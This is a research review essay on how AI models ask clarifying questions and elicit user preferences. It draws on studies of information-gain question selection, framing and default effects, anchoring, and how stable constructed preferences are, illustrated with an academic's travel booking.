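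The assumption is much less plausible for taste. Two people who both want the afternoon plan with the boat trip may disagree about whether they want to be outdoors, because one of them may just like boats. The method also takes a lot of computation. With 20 solutions and five candidate questions, the model has to generate 100 simulated answers before the user sees a question.

### Learning from other people's answers

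In *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language*, Wang, Zollo and colleagues (2025) train a small language model to predict how a new person will answer the next question, given their answers so far. The model learns this from earlier people's answers, without a list of hypotheses. A good question is one whose answer is likely to reduce the model's uncertainty about how the person would answer the questions not yet asked.

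They tested this on political surveys, students' answers to mathematics questions, and a version of 20 Questions. In each trial, the model chose from 20 questions and then predicted the answers to five others. It predicted better than the baselines on all three datasets. Choosing questions well, rather than at random, helped most with unusual answers, which makes sense because a model can guess a common answer without asking. For answers that fewer than 30% of people gave, the relative gain over random choice was more than ten times the overall gain in mathematics and 20 Questions, and five times in the surveys.

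When Wang and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B without this training to choose questions in 20 Questions, accuracy on the unusual answers was almost 15% lower than with random questions. Yet BED-LLM raised the same model's success rate on celebrities from 10% to 58% without training it. BED-LLM may work without training because it writes down its hypotheses and checks them, whereas Wang and colleagues' model predicts answers directly from earlier answers.

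A large travel company might have enough records to train such a model, but an assistant that helps with one unusual request won't. The method also assumes that the order of earlier questions doesn't affect an answer, and Wang and colleagues shuffle the order during training. If query theory is right, this assumption fails for unformed preferences, because earlier questions change what comes to mind.

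### Rewarding questions that reveal the goal

An assistant that books and buys things has to decide whether to ask at all. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, train a small model to make this decision. It watches another model, the agent, use the tools of a simulated shop or airline, and it can put a question to the customer after any step. In training, the program knows the customer's true goal and rewards each question by

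R = (1/L) · [log P(goal | conversation, question, answer) − log P(goal | conversation)]

P is the model's probability for the goal text, and L is the length of that text in tokens. The reward is positive if the answer makes the true goal more likely under the model. Asking nothing has a reward of 0, and a distracting question can have a negative reward. After training, the model can ask a question without generating and scoring a list of candidates.

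Across five agents, the average success rate rose from 23.6% without questions to 27.3%, with 1.2 questions and 0.3 extra steps per task. An untrained model several times larger asked 2.6 questions per task, and success was 23.0%, slightly lower than without questions. When Deng and colleagues varied the maximum number of questions, success was highest at a moderate limit and declined at higher ones, perhaps because the extra conversation distracted the agent.

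The improvement is modest partly because vague requests caused few of the failures. One agent succeeded in 15.4% of tasks with a vague request, 17.8% with the trained questioner and only 18.0% with the full instructions. The questioner therefore achieved most of the gain that full instructions provided. But the airline test had only 50 tasks, so a three-point difference there is one or two tasks.

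### Training without a score for information

*Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues, 2025) uses profiles of known users to teach a model to ask questions. A large model starts with a profile of someone's taste in films, sorts the items in it from general to specific, and writes a question about each one. The program then deletes the items one at a time, starting with the most specific, until nothing is left. A smaller model trains on the same steps in reverse. Given a partly empty profile, it learns to ask the question that would restore the next item.

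The trained model usually asked about genre and era first, then directors and visual style, and finally details such as special effects. After up to ten questions, the profile it rebuilt shared more wording with the true one. ROUGE, which measures this overlap, rose from 0.40 to 0.68, and BLEU, a similar measure, rose from 0.28 to 0.49. The model covered more of the profile, but these scores don't measure whether its film recommendations would have been better. This order of questions seems sensible for people too, since most can name a genre they like, but nobody tested it on them.

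In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) include the user's effort in the reward. They take precise programming and research tasks, make the requests vague, and give the precise version to a simulated user. If an agent asks only questions that the precise version answers, it earns a bonus of 0.05. It loses 0.1 for each question that makes the user say "I don't know", and 0.5 for each one that would require the user to look something up. The agent also earns up to 1 for doing the task well, and a little more for asking questions the way the user prefers.

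On a programming task with vague requests, the training raised the score for finding the right part of the code from 38.6 to 56.3 out of 100. The share of sessions that required little effort from the user rose from 44% to 76%. Without the penalties, this share fell to 38%. The trained agent asked a question in every session that began with a vague request, but rarely asked when the request was precise.

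Sun and colleagues then had 33 people with programming experience work with three agents on 100 tasks. The participants gave the trained agent an overall score of 3.75, compared with 3.45 for the same model before training and 3.79 for OpenAI's GPT-5. They said it asked roughly the right number of questions in 79% of sessions. It had rarely asked simulated users high-effort questions, but it asked the participants more of them than the other agents did. Some participants also complained that it asked generic questions, or repeated itself when they didn't have the details it asked for.

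### The price of a question

The penalties of 0.1 and 0.5 are choices by the designers. Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, work out how many questions are worth asking at a given price. In their model, a user has n yes-or-no preferences. The assistant asks about k of them and guesses the rest, and B of its guesses are wrong. The user's benefit is

n − k − B

so one question costs as much as one wrong guess. Users belong to two groups with opposite tastes, but each preference has a chance p of differing from the group's.

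Suppose the academic's trip involves ten such preferences, the groups are equally large and p is 10%. If the assistant asks nothing, it gets half of them wrong, for a benefit of 5. One question usually reveals the group and raises the benefit to 7.38. A second lowers it to 6.56. If p is 40%, knowing the group helps little in predicting the individual's preferences, so even one question lowers the benefit, from 5 to 4.68.

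Now suppose p is 10% again but 90% of travellers belong to one group. Asking nothing gives an average benefit of 8.2, and asking one question reduces it to 7.38, so the assistant should guess what the majority wants. A typical majority traveller then has nine out of ten preferences met, and a typical minority traveller has one. Park and colleagues show that a designer who gives more weight to users who do badly may want the assistant to ask more, though not always.

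They tested the idea on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, counting each question as equivalent to 0.3 wrong guesses. Asking four questions gave the highest average benefit. With a strong aversion to inequality, the best number rose to nine and then to all ten. The first two questions did not raise the average benefit, so an assistant that judged each question by its immediate benefit would have asked none. The proof behind the stopping rule from robot learning is about bits of information and doesn't apply to the quality of the final choice.

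This model assumes that every question takes the same effort to answer and that every answer is correct. Neither assumption holds when a preference is unformed. The academic can give the dates in seconds, but working out what an hour is worth takes effort, and the answer may still be unreliable. The assistant should therefore apply a larger penalty to the second question and expect to learn less from the answer.

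### Simulated users who always have an answer

Most of these results depend on a simulated user, and the simulations differ in what happens when the user has no answer:

| Study | Who answered the questions | What happened without an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Choudhury and colleagues (films) | A language model with a full description of the user's taste | It could pick "none of the above" |
| Kobalczyk and colleagues | A language model that knew the animal, or a correct program | They left this case out as random noise |
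| Wang and colleagues | Records of real people, or a language model that knew the object | The test used questions with known answers |
| Deng and colleagues | A language model that knew the goal | The goal was always complete |
| Montazeralghaem and colleagues | A language model with a film profile | The program recorded "No Preference" |
| Sun and colleagues | A language model with the precise request, then 33 people | The agent lost 0.1 in training |
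| Park and colleagues | A formula, or 5,000 real sushi rankings | This could not happen |

Only Sun and colleagues had people answer a model's questions live. Those people could look up the answers in the full problem description and a correct solution, which makes them like a user with an unstated preference. Wang and colleagues' data also came from real people, survey respondents and students, but they had answered before the model chose any questions. Some of the survey answers may have been non-attitudes, which a model can learn to predict without learning what anybody wants.

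These studies give good evidence that scoring or training helps a model find information that exists, but very little evidence about preferences that don't exist yet. Deng and colleagues made their simulated customer reveal details only in reply to a specific and relevant question, so that the questioner couldn't earn rewards with vague ones. But this customer already knows all the details, so a better question will always get them out.

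The two simulations that include "I don't know" don't follow up on that answer. Montazeralghaem and colleagues turn it into "No Preference", so the assistant would conclude that the academic doesn't mind which hotel it books, when they may care a great deal once they see the rooms. They also trained their simulated user to leave fewer questions unanswered. That was reasonable, since the original had missed answers in the profile, but it made the simulated user less like someone who is unsure.

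Sun and colleagues' penalty makes sense when the agent asks for a fact the user doesn't have, but it could discourage useful questions when the user hasn't formed a preference. If the academic doesn't know what an hour is worth, the agent loses 0.1 for asking, so it may learn to guess without mentioning the tradeoff. A better reward would let the agent recover the 0.1 if it followed "I don't know" with two sample flights and the academic could then choose between them.

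BED-LLM would need a different fix. Its answer model assumes the user will answer, so it would probably give "I don't know" less than a 20% chance under every hypothesis. If the program treated that reply like any other, the filter would discard every hypothesis. An answer made up on the spot could do nearly as much damage. The price user and the time user each give the answer that fits their values 95% of the time. If the academic picks the cheap flight on a whim, the filter removes the time user, who had only a 5% chance of giving that answer. If the academic picks the fast flight next time, the filter removes the price user too, and no hypothesis is left. An ordinary Bayesian update would return to even odds after both answers.

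Letting the simulated user reply "I don't know" would expose these faults, but people with unformed preferences often answer anyway. A more realistic simulation would also have some users make up an answer that depends on the question's wording or on which option came first. And it would let an example or explanation change what the user can answer later, as COPREF and DiscoverLLM do.

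## How wording, defaults and drafts shape the answer

A storm cancels the academic's flight, and the assistant finds two ways to get them to the conference. The first is a seat that would get them there in time for two of the six sessions they want to attend. The second is a standby ticket for an earlier plane, which would give them a one-in-three chance of attending all six and a two-in-three chance of attending none. The assistant could describe the first option as "you attend two sessions" or "you miss four". People tend to respond differently to these descriptions, even though they mean the same thing. This is a *framing effect*, a change in answers caused by a question's wording or presentation rather than its substance.

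Wording may influence people more when they are working out an answer on the spot, because they have less to go on than someone with a settled preference.

### Gains and losses

In 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes to fight a disease expected to kill 600 people. One would save 200 of them for certain. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Most people chose the certain programme. When Tversky and Kahneman described the same programmes by how many people would die, most people chose the gamble.

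In Tversky and Kahneman's explanation, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point, and the wording affects which starting point they use. Each additional life saved or lost also affects them less than the one before. Saving 200 people therefore feels more than a third as good as saving 600, so people tend to prefer saving 200 for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. Losing 400 feels more than two-thirds as bad as losing 600, so when the same options are described as deaths, people tend to prefer the gamble.

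*Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014) repeated this experiment and several other well-known ones with 6,344 people in 36 samples. The framing effect was about half its original size (0.60 standard deviations, down from 1.13), but it was statistically significant in 86% of the samples. If people are otherwise evenly split, an effect of 0.60 means the share choosing a given option differs by nearly 30 percentage points between the two wordings.

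An easy remedy is to give both halves, as in "You attend two sessions and miss four." This takes hardly any longer to read. Klein and colleagues didn't test it, and one half still has to come first, which could affect the answer.

The assistant could also state the downside of every option. Survey researchers sometimes do something similar by giving people an argument against the answer they have just chosen and then asking again. *Taking Another Look at Counterarguments* (Marshall, 2018) reports that a third to a half of people typically switched in past studies. Those who switched may not have thought of the argument before, or they may just have gone along with the last thing they heard.

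An assistant could manipulate the result by arguing against only one of the answers. Suppose 40 out of 100 users agree to automatic rebooking and 60 refuse. If the assistant argues only with those who refuse, and a third of them switch, 60 users now agree. If it argues with both groups and a third of each switch, about 47 agree. The assistant can avoid this bias by stating the downside of each answer before it asks.

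The extra text takes time to read. In Hossain and colleagues' test, the fullest permission prompts took people at least twice as long as the shortest. The extra time seems reasonable for an expensive rebooking, but not for every search.

### "Forbid" and "not allow"

In 1941, Donald Rugg published an experiment in which one group of Americans said whether the government should allow public speeches against democracy, and another group said whether it should forbid them. In the first group, 62% would not allow the speeches, while only 46% of the second group would forbid them.

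Klein and colleagues found the same asymmetry. Their paper greatly overstated its size because of a coding error, but their corrected figure, published in 2019, is still 0.76 standard deviations, compared with 0.46 in Rugg's data.

The asymmetry is stronger in some experiments than in others. *Positive, negative, and bipolar questions* (Kamoen, Holleman and van den Bergh, 2013) summarises a meta-analysis that Holleman published in 1999. On average, people were considerably more likely to say "no" to forbidding something than "yes" to allowing it, but the difference varied so much that some experiments could be expected to show the opposite.

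The asymmetry between "forbid" and "allow" questions has at least two explanations. *Not forbidding isn't allowing*, which reports four experiments with 1,008 German adults, attributes it to indifferent people, who say "no" to both questions because they don't want to forbid the thing or to allow it. *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'* argues that both questions are equally valid, but that the verb affects how people with similar attitudes translate them into "yes" or "no". The first explanation is more worrying for an assistant, because users with unformed preferences might also say "no" to both questions.

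Permission prompts can use either wording:

> Allow the assistant to read your mailbox?
>
> Block the assistant from reading your mailbox?

Answering "no" keeps the assistant out with the first wording but lets it in with the second. If Rugg's percentages applied here, 62 out of 100 users would keep the assistant out with the first wording and 46 with the second. The gap for mailboxes could be quite different, but a company that wants access to as many mailboxes as possible has a reason to try the second wording.

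The prompt could instead name both outcomes, "Read my mailbox" and "Stay out of my mailbox". Kamoen and colleagues tested a similar format in 12 experiments, in which people rated texts using 13 pairs of opposites. Some people rated how personal a text was, some how impersonal it was, and others placed it on a scale between the two. For five of the pairs, the negative wording reliably produced more favourable ratings. People asked how impersonal a text was rated it 0.59 points more personal, on a scale of about seven points, than people asked how personal it was. The two-sided scale gave about the same results as the positive wording.

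A prompt that names both outcomes might get much the same answers as "Allow?", rather than a result halfway between the two. It would still be clearer, because the user could see what each answer does. Just adding "or not?" is unlikely to change answers much. The survey researchers Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser concluded that this kind of formal balance makes little or no difference. Spelling out the alternative can matter more. *Replication of Two GSS Question Form Effect Experiments* (1988) describes a test in the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, that replaced an agree-or-disagree statement about women in politics with a balanced choice. This changed people's answers in 1974 and generally did so again in 1982.

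Reversing the wording is a useful check. A company can ask half its users the "allow" question and the other half the "block" question, which takes no extra time for anyone. An assistant with a single user would have to ask that person both questions, and they might reasonably wonder whether it was trying to catch them in a contradiction.

Even if the wording affects the result, the assistant has to choose one version. For access to private data, "allow" seems better, because an undecided user who says "no" keeps the assistant out and can let it in later. Once the assistant has read a private message, the user can't undo that.

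A "not sure" button gives undecided users another way to answer. In the same American survey, adding a "don't know" option to a question about how courts treat criminals also changed the results in both years. The button takes little time to use, but any explanation or example that follows takes more. While the user remains unsure, the assistant's access to the mailbox still has to be either on or off.

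### Defaults

A *default* is the option that takes effect if the user doesn't choose another. Researchers at Columbia Business School's Center for Decision Sciences combined 58 studies of defaults with a total of 73,675 participants. On average, preselecting an option shifted decisions towards it by 0.63 to 0.68 standard deviations. The center translates this into a 27% advantage for the preselected option when there are two options. The effects varied widely between studies, so the average doesn't reliably predict the effect of any one preselected checkbox.

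Users may keep a default because it saves effort or because they take it as a recommendation. They may also feel that they already have it and would lose something by changing it. According to query theory, they would then think of reasons to keep it before reasons to change it.

Across four experiments and a meta-analysis, White, Jiang and Albarracín (*The Limits of Defaults*, 2021) found that short decision times increased the advantage of defaults that automatically endorse an action. A ticked box beside "Rebook automatically" is therefore likely to influence an academic rushing to the airport more than one with a free evening.

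One remedy is to leave both boxes empty and require a choice, but that takes a click and perhaps some thought, and an impatient user may just click the first box. It also doesn't help when a flight is cancelled while the academic is asleep, because the assistant has to do something, even if that is to wait.

If a default is unavoidable, the assistant can explain it: "I'll leave your booking alone unless you tell me otherwise, because a new ticket may not be refundable." *Options to design more ethical and still successful default nudges* includes disclosing the intent among the characteristics that affect whether a default is legitimate, and raises the question of whether making a default more legitimate makes it less effective. That would be a drawback for a campaign to increase retirement saving, but an assistant trying to find out what the academic prefers should welcome a weaker default.

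### Earlier questions and extra options

An earlier question can change the answer to a later one. *Lack of replication or generalization?* (Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues, 2022) recounts a 1948 experiment in which 37% of Americans were willing to let communist reporters into the United States. Among those first asked whether a communist country should admit American reporters, 73% were willing. The first question brings up a norm of even-handedness, which makes it awkward to demand access for American reporters and refuse it to communist ones.

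Klein and colleagues repeated this with North Korea or another suitable country and found an effect of 0.30 standard deviations, or about 15 percentage points if people are otherwise evenly split. An assistant could cause a similar effect by accident. It might ask, "Should the hotel tell you straight away if there's a problem with your room?" and then, "May I give the hotel your mobile number?" The academic might have said no to the second question if it had come first.

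Varying the order between users is easy and shows whether order matters. It also stops the effect from always favouring the same answer, but each person's answer may still depend on the order they saw, and researchers can't fix that afterwards. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) trained a program on people's choices between pairs of paths in a game, and added a copy of each choice with the two paths swapped. This keeps the program from learning to favour whichever path comes first, but it can't undo any influence the order had on the person who chose.

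The set of options also affects what people choose. In Carlson and Bond's hotel studies, adding a plainly worse decoy drew people towards the hotel it resembled. This is probably because the two original hotels are hard to compare, but one is obviously better than the decoy, which gives people an easy reason to choose it. An assistant that pads a shortlist with a worse version of its favourite could unintentionally have the same effect. Carlson and Bond's remedy, thinking about the features first, takes longer than looking at a shortlist, so it makes more sense for a week's stay than for one night.

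The range of answers offered can influence what people report. In 1985, Norbert Schwarz and colleagues asked people how much television they watched each day. One group's options ran from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours". The other group's lowest option was "up to two and a half hours". Fewer people in the first group reported watching more than two and a half hours. People seem to infer from the options what is normal and place themselves accordingly. Klein and colleagues found that the range offered had an effect of 0.49 standard deviations.

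Those people were reporting something they did every day. An academic choosing a spending limit for the first time has no such experience to draw on. They might pick $50 from a list of $25, $50 and $100, and $250 from a list of $100, $250 and $500. Adding "none of these" and "not sure" to the list would at least let them avoid endorsing a number they had never considered. An empty box would remove the hint, but people often supply a figure because someone asked for one.

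### Drafts as starting points

A draft gives the user many answers at once, and each can become an *anchor*, a starting point from which people adjust too little. Klein and colleagues tested anchoring with questions of fact, such as the population of Chicago. People first saw a figure that was clearly too high or too low, then gave their own estimate. The effects were statistically significant in all 36 samples and ranged from 1.17 to 2.42 standard deviations, and the largest was far bigger than any effect the project found outside anchoring.

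A draft itinerary with a $240 hotel could affect the academic's budget in the same way. They may consider whether $240 is a little too much and settle on $210, without asking themselves whether $120 would be enough. The Chicago experiment can't establish this, because its question had a correct answer that people didn't know. But Weber and Johnson report that even digits from a Social Security number influenced the prices students put on a gamble.

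People can also become fixated on what an AI has made, like the participant in Kim, Xia and colleagues' preliminary study who couldn't think of anything better than a polished app. One remark can't show how common the problem is, but it illustrates why approval can be hard to interpret. A user who says "looks good" may mean that the draft matches what they wanted, or they may no longer be able to imagine any other version.

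The apparent source of a suggestion can also affect people's answers. Klein and colleagues asked people how much they agreed with a quotation in favour of "a little rebellion", attributed to either George Washington or Osama bin Laden. Agreement was 0.32 standard deviations higher when the quotation was attributed to Washington. On a travel site, "recommended by our experts" may have a similar but milder effect.

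The assistant could ask for the academic's budget before showing any hotel, so that the draft can't influence the answer. But an academic with no budget in mind may make one up. The assistant could instead show the range of prices first, in the style of Carlson and Bond's preparation. The academic would then have no single number to start from, although the lowest and highest prices might become anchors themselves.

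Several drafts also give the academic more than one starting point, but reading three itineraries instead of one is worth the time only if the itineraries differ in ways that matter.

### Changing the question on purpose

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to use this kind of influence to make people's answers fit a model. A program that learns from people's choices needs a model of how they choose, and it learns the wrong thing if they choose differently. The usual solution is to find a model that fits people better.

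The participants played a game in which a van makes deliveries on a grid. It loses a point for every move, gains one for every coin and earns 50 for reaching its destination. Everyone learned these rules first, so the researchers knew what each person was meant to aim for. The participants then compared pairs of short paths that began in the same place.

The researchers wanted to move people towards one of two models. Under *partial return*, people prefer the path that scores more points, Σr. Under *regret*, they prefer the path that wastes fewer of the points they could have had:

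regret = V(start) − [Σr + V(end)]

Here V is the largest number of points that the van could still earn from a given position. (This version of the formula applies when moves have no random consequences.)

For example, the van might have two possible paths of three moves each. On the first, it collects two coins, scores −1 and ends where it can still earn 42 points. On the second, it collects no coins and scores −3, but ends where it can still earn 48. The first path has the better partial return, but the second has less regret because it leads to a total of up to 45 points instead of 41.

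In the main wording experiment, one group answered the neutral-sounding question "Which path do you prefer?" A second group answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", meant to favour partial return. A third answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?", meant to favour regret. Other experiments displayed the points or the regret beside each path, or trained people to judge by one of them. The table shows how often people's choices agreed with each model, with and without the attempt to influence them.

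| What the researchers did | People per group | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the relevant figures | 39 to 43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Trained people to follow the model | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Trained them, then used a different game | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Changed only the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

The question about immediate outcomes raised agreement with partial return by about ten percentage points. The question about decision-making made no significant difference, possibly because people already tended to judge the paths that way. The ten-point increase was statistically significant, but the test treated each choice as a separate data point. Each group had only nine people, who made about 50 choices each, so one or two unusual participants could have had a large effect.

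The effect of a new wording is also hard to predict. In a follow-up with ten people per group, the game had tunnels that moved the van to a random place. The researchers reused the question about decision-making and added a new one, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" Neither question moved people significantly towards the intended model, and the new question moved them significantly towards a different model on one of the two measures.

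The technique can make answers more accurate when people already have a goal and the program would otherwise misread how they express it. In the main wording experiment, the program more often learned to play nearly as well as possible when it was trained on answers to either reworded question. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues stress that they were trying to change how people express their goals, not the goals themselves. The participants also had clear goals to express, and chose "can't tell" for only about 2% to 4% of the pairs in that experiment.

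But people will also follow a rule they don't fully accept. After the training experiment, participants rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 ("always disagreed") to 7 ("always agreed"). People followed both rules about 75% of the time, but the average rating was 6.3 for regret and only 4.2 for partial return. When the game changed after training, people followed the partial-return rule 86% of the time and rated it 4.8 on average. So answers that fit the model better aren't necessarily closer to what people want.

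The same applies to the academic. "Which flight is better value?" and "Which flight would leave you in better shape for your talk?" are both clearer than "Which do you prefer?", because the assistant knows what the answer is about. If it asks both and then asks how the academic would weigh them, it may get a more accurate picture of what the academic wants. If it asks only about value and records the answer as an overall preference, it has steered the academic towards the cheap flight. This mistake would be harder to catch than one in the game, where the researchers could check what the program had learned against the real rules, because nobody has a list of the academic's real preferences.

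### Whether any question is neutral

Influence is a fault when it moves the academic's answer away from what they already know they want, but if they are constructing the preference as they answer, there is no earlier answer to protect. Some influence is also hard to avoid, since every question has some wording and every list of options has some order. Telling people "I'll remember this for future trips" may also change what they say. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research in which people adjusted their answers when they believed the answers would train a system, and sometimes overrode their own judgment to teach it what they thought it should learn.

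Even when no wording is neutral, some questions are better than others, which is the idea behind Payne and colleagues' building code. A good question covers the consequences that matter and doesn't present one side more favourably. The user should also still accept their answer after seeing how else the assistant could have asked. "You attend two sessions and miss four" meets these standards better than "you attend two sessions". Influence seems like a fault if it would stop working once the user noticed it, but not if it comes from pointing out a real consequence.

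The objection is that this gives too much power to whoever writes the question. In 1974, Schuman and Presser asked Americans whether someone should be allowed to make a speech against churches and religion in their community. Support rose from 65.8% to 71.7% when the question said "allowed the freedom to speak" instead of "allowed to speak".

Silber and colleagues repeated the experiment with 23,370 people in 11 countries. The extra words made a difference in the United States, Canada, Germany, Taiwan and the Netherlands, but not in the other six. They conclude that the effect appears only where people particularly value freedom. This suggests that the wording reminded people of something they already cared about. A defender of better framings could call that an improvement, since the speaker would lose some freedom if the town said no.

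But the question could just as truthfully have mentioned the freedom to insult other people's faith. Asking for completeness doesn't settle which reminders to include, because no question can include them all, and people who disagree about the speech will probably disagree about what a balanced question would include. Reflection doesn't fully solve the problem either, because an academic who was steered towards the cheap flight may come to think of themselves as thrifty and sincerely endorse the choice.

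The objection is strongest when the question's writer gains from one of the answers. A travel company that earns commission could mention both price and comfort in a question, put comfort first, and preselect the more expensive hotel. It could defend each decision separately, even though all of them favour its income.

Someone has to write the question, and some wordings are still better than others. Mentioning the four missed sessions is better than leaving them out. But to judge whether the question is fair, people need to know not just what it says but who chose the wording, what they gain from it, and whether anyone has compared it with the alternatives. A company could let people with no stake in the answer write the question, or publish what happened when it reversed the wording for half its users.

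The company could also make the less profitable answer the default, so that the academic would have to actively choose the hotel that earns the company more. Sometimes that hotel would be better for the academic, and some users would miss it because they never changed the default. But the company would at least have no financial reason to hide this drawback.

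## What an answer is worth afterwards

Suppose the assistant offers a ten-hour flight for $400 and a six-hour flight for $520, and the academic picks the slower one. The assistant books it and saves the answer for next time. By then the academic may feel differently, or the old answer may not fit the new trip. Asking the question can also affect the current booking, because people seem to check an assistant's work less carefully after it asks what they want.

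### How long a constructed preference lasts

Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008), in *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, asked 28 students to rate features of a job, such as a cubicle or a 35-minute commute, from −5 (highly undesirable) to +5. The students then chose between two imaginary offers. One paid more and had longer holidays, while the other had a private office and a shorter commute. They rated the features again right after choosing and a week later.

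Before the students saw the offers, their ratings favoured the job they would choose by 0.41 points on average. Right after the choice, they favoured it by 0.95 points. A week later the difference was 0.10, which was not significantly different from the initial 0.41. So people seem to exaggerate a mild preference to make a decision easier, and the exaggeration fades afterwards.

The change in ratings can fade quickly. In a second experiment, 82 students made two such choices and rated the features again 10 to 15 minutes later. By then, three of the four groups had returned to roughly their original ratings. The exception was the group that had chosen the better-paid job despite its cubicle and long commute. Their ratings favoured that job by 0.31 points at the start and 1.19 at the end. Simon and colleagues have no clear explanation, but they suggest that people may think differently when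 they give up comfort for money, as an academic does when accepting a layover to save $120.

The first experiment suggests that this group's shift also fades within a week, though only about 16 of its 28 students chose the better-paid job. Those students also rated the importance of salary, holidays, office and commute from 0 to 8. Their ratings for the things on which their chosen job was worse fell from 5.7 to 4.6 when they chose, and had recovered only to 4.8 a week later. An assistant that saves how important the academic considers travel time may therefore be saving the part of the answer that is slowest to return to normal.

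The choices mostly followed preferences the students already had, so which option someone picks may be more reliable than how strongly they say they prefer it. If the academic picks the slow flight and adds that they "really don't care about time", the assistant should probably rely more on the choice than on the remark.

Other studies disagree about how long such changes last. In *When Flexibility Is Stable*, people still rated smells differently a week after a difficult choice between them. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* found no differences in ratings of faces after two weeks, but cites research by Sharot and colleagues in which changes lasted more than two years. Simon and colleagues expect a shift to last longer when the features are new to the person or when the person keeps returning to the decision.

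### Hard choices change more often

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues asked people which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney. In the larger of their two studies, 82 people took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks, and six of the cases recurred in a different layout. People gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time in the three easy cases and 86% to 88% of the time in the three designed to divide opinion. Answers were less stable when people found a case difficult.

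If someone gives their usual answer to a question 86% of the time, their answers on two occasions will differ about 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). If they give it 99% of the time, the two answers will differ only about 2% of the time. One changed answer to a hard question is therefore weak evidence that the person has changed their mind.

Asking people "Are you sure?" right after they answer would not catch much of this. After each choice, a window showed people which patient was about to get the kidney and let them go back. They did so in fewer than 2% of trials, even in the difficult cases.

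Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a similar study with 404 people and found that participants changed their answers 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the case. Some seemed to consider fewer features as the sessions went on, while others varied without an obvious pattern. An assistant that overwrites an old answer with the latest one may therefore be replacing a thoughtful choice with a hasty one.

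### Testing an answer by asking again

Companies train language models partly on people's ratings of replies. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that companies should first check whether those ratings express preferences. They propose repeating a question later, rewording it, reordering the options, and comparing answers to different questions about the same value. An answer that changes over time may be a non-attitude, while one that changes with the wording was probably constructed on the spot.

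Asking a question again is much better at exposing an unreliable answer than at confirming a reliable one. Suppose the academic either has a settled preference, and gives the answer that fits it 99% of the time, or picks one of the two flights at random. Two answers will match 98% of the time in the first case and 50% in the second. A match therefore only about doubles the odds that the preference is settled, and raises them even less if the academic remembers the earlier answer. A mismatch is 25 times as likely if the academic is picking at random.

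Ghafouri and colleagues applied the first two tests to PRISM, an existing collection of people's ratings of chatbot replies. They looked for cases where the same person had rated very similar items twice. In 136 of 683 cases, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. In 44 of these, the prompt, the reply and the model were all identical. The researchers judged 25 of the 44 to be non-attitudes and 14 to be constructed preferences. One person rated the same polite reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100.

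The other dataset, PluriHarms, contains people's ratings of how harmful various requests to an AI are. When the same person rated two requests that the researchers considered equivalent, the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded version.

These inconsistencies affected the overall results. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters from PluriHarms, the majority judgment of whether a request was harmful flipped for 18.6% of requests. The more consistent half of the raters also gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average, so the inconsistent ratings did not cancel out.

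But this doesn't show that the new majorities were closer to what people really think. Someone who rates almost everything near 100 will look very consistent because the scale leaves little room for their ratings to differ. Removing inconsistent raters may therefore favour strict ones. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would produce better-trained models.

Their own survey on wording adds little. It had 15 participants and two pairs of harm questions, and only one pair showed a statistically significant effect. The one pair they print is about how to find an app's weaknesses, and only one version includes the words "without exploiting them", so people had some reason to rate the two differently. The reported figures are also hard to reconcile. They imply that the average rating moved by about 26 points for one pair, yet only about 13% of participants,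 or two people, moved by 15 points or more on either pair. This is possible only if those two moved almost the full length of the scale and everyone else moved by nearly 15 points.

### Consistent answers to a misread question

An answer can pass all these tests and still mislead. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of raters who judge whether a reply is "helpful". One takes this to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical. Each rater could be consistent for years, and their disagreements would look like differences in taste.

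Similarly, the assistant might ask whether the academic wants a "flexible" ticket. The academic says yes every time, believing that flexible tickets are refundable, but the airline only means that passengers can change the date. Repeating the question or swapping the options won't reveal the mistake. Rewording helps only if the new version says what the ticket allows: "You could change the date for free, but you couldn't get your money back. Is that worth $60?"

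Reading the answer back is also a weak check. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people chose the better of two AI replies and then explained their choice. On some trials, the explanation page secretly presented the reply they had rejected as the one they had picked. People missed 91% of these swaps and often gave reasons for preferring the reply they had rejected. The replies were unfamiliar and meant little to them, so they might notice a swapped flight more often. Still, if the assistant says "You prefer cheap flights, right?" and the academic says yes, this may show only that the statement sounded plausible.

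### Checking less after being asked

Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, tested whether clarifying questions affect how carefully people check an assistant's answers. Each of the 180 participants worked through three everyday decisions, such as choosing a flat or planning a trip to New York. The assistant asked half the participants two questions before each recommendation and asked the other half none.

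Each decision had three parts, and each part combined a firm requirement with a matter of taste. In the New York trip, the hotel had to cost less than $360 before tax, including compulsory fees, but could be either quiet or central. The assistant asked only about taste. Each person then saw three recommendations, one that met every requirement and two that each broke one. For someone who wanted quiet, a faulty recommendation might be a hotel on a quiet street for $339 plus a compulsory $45 fee, which is $24 over the limit.

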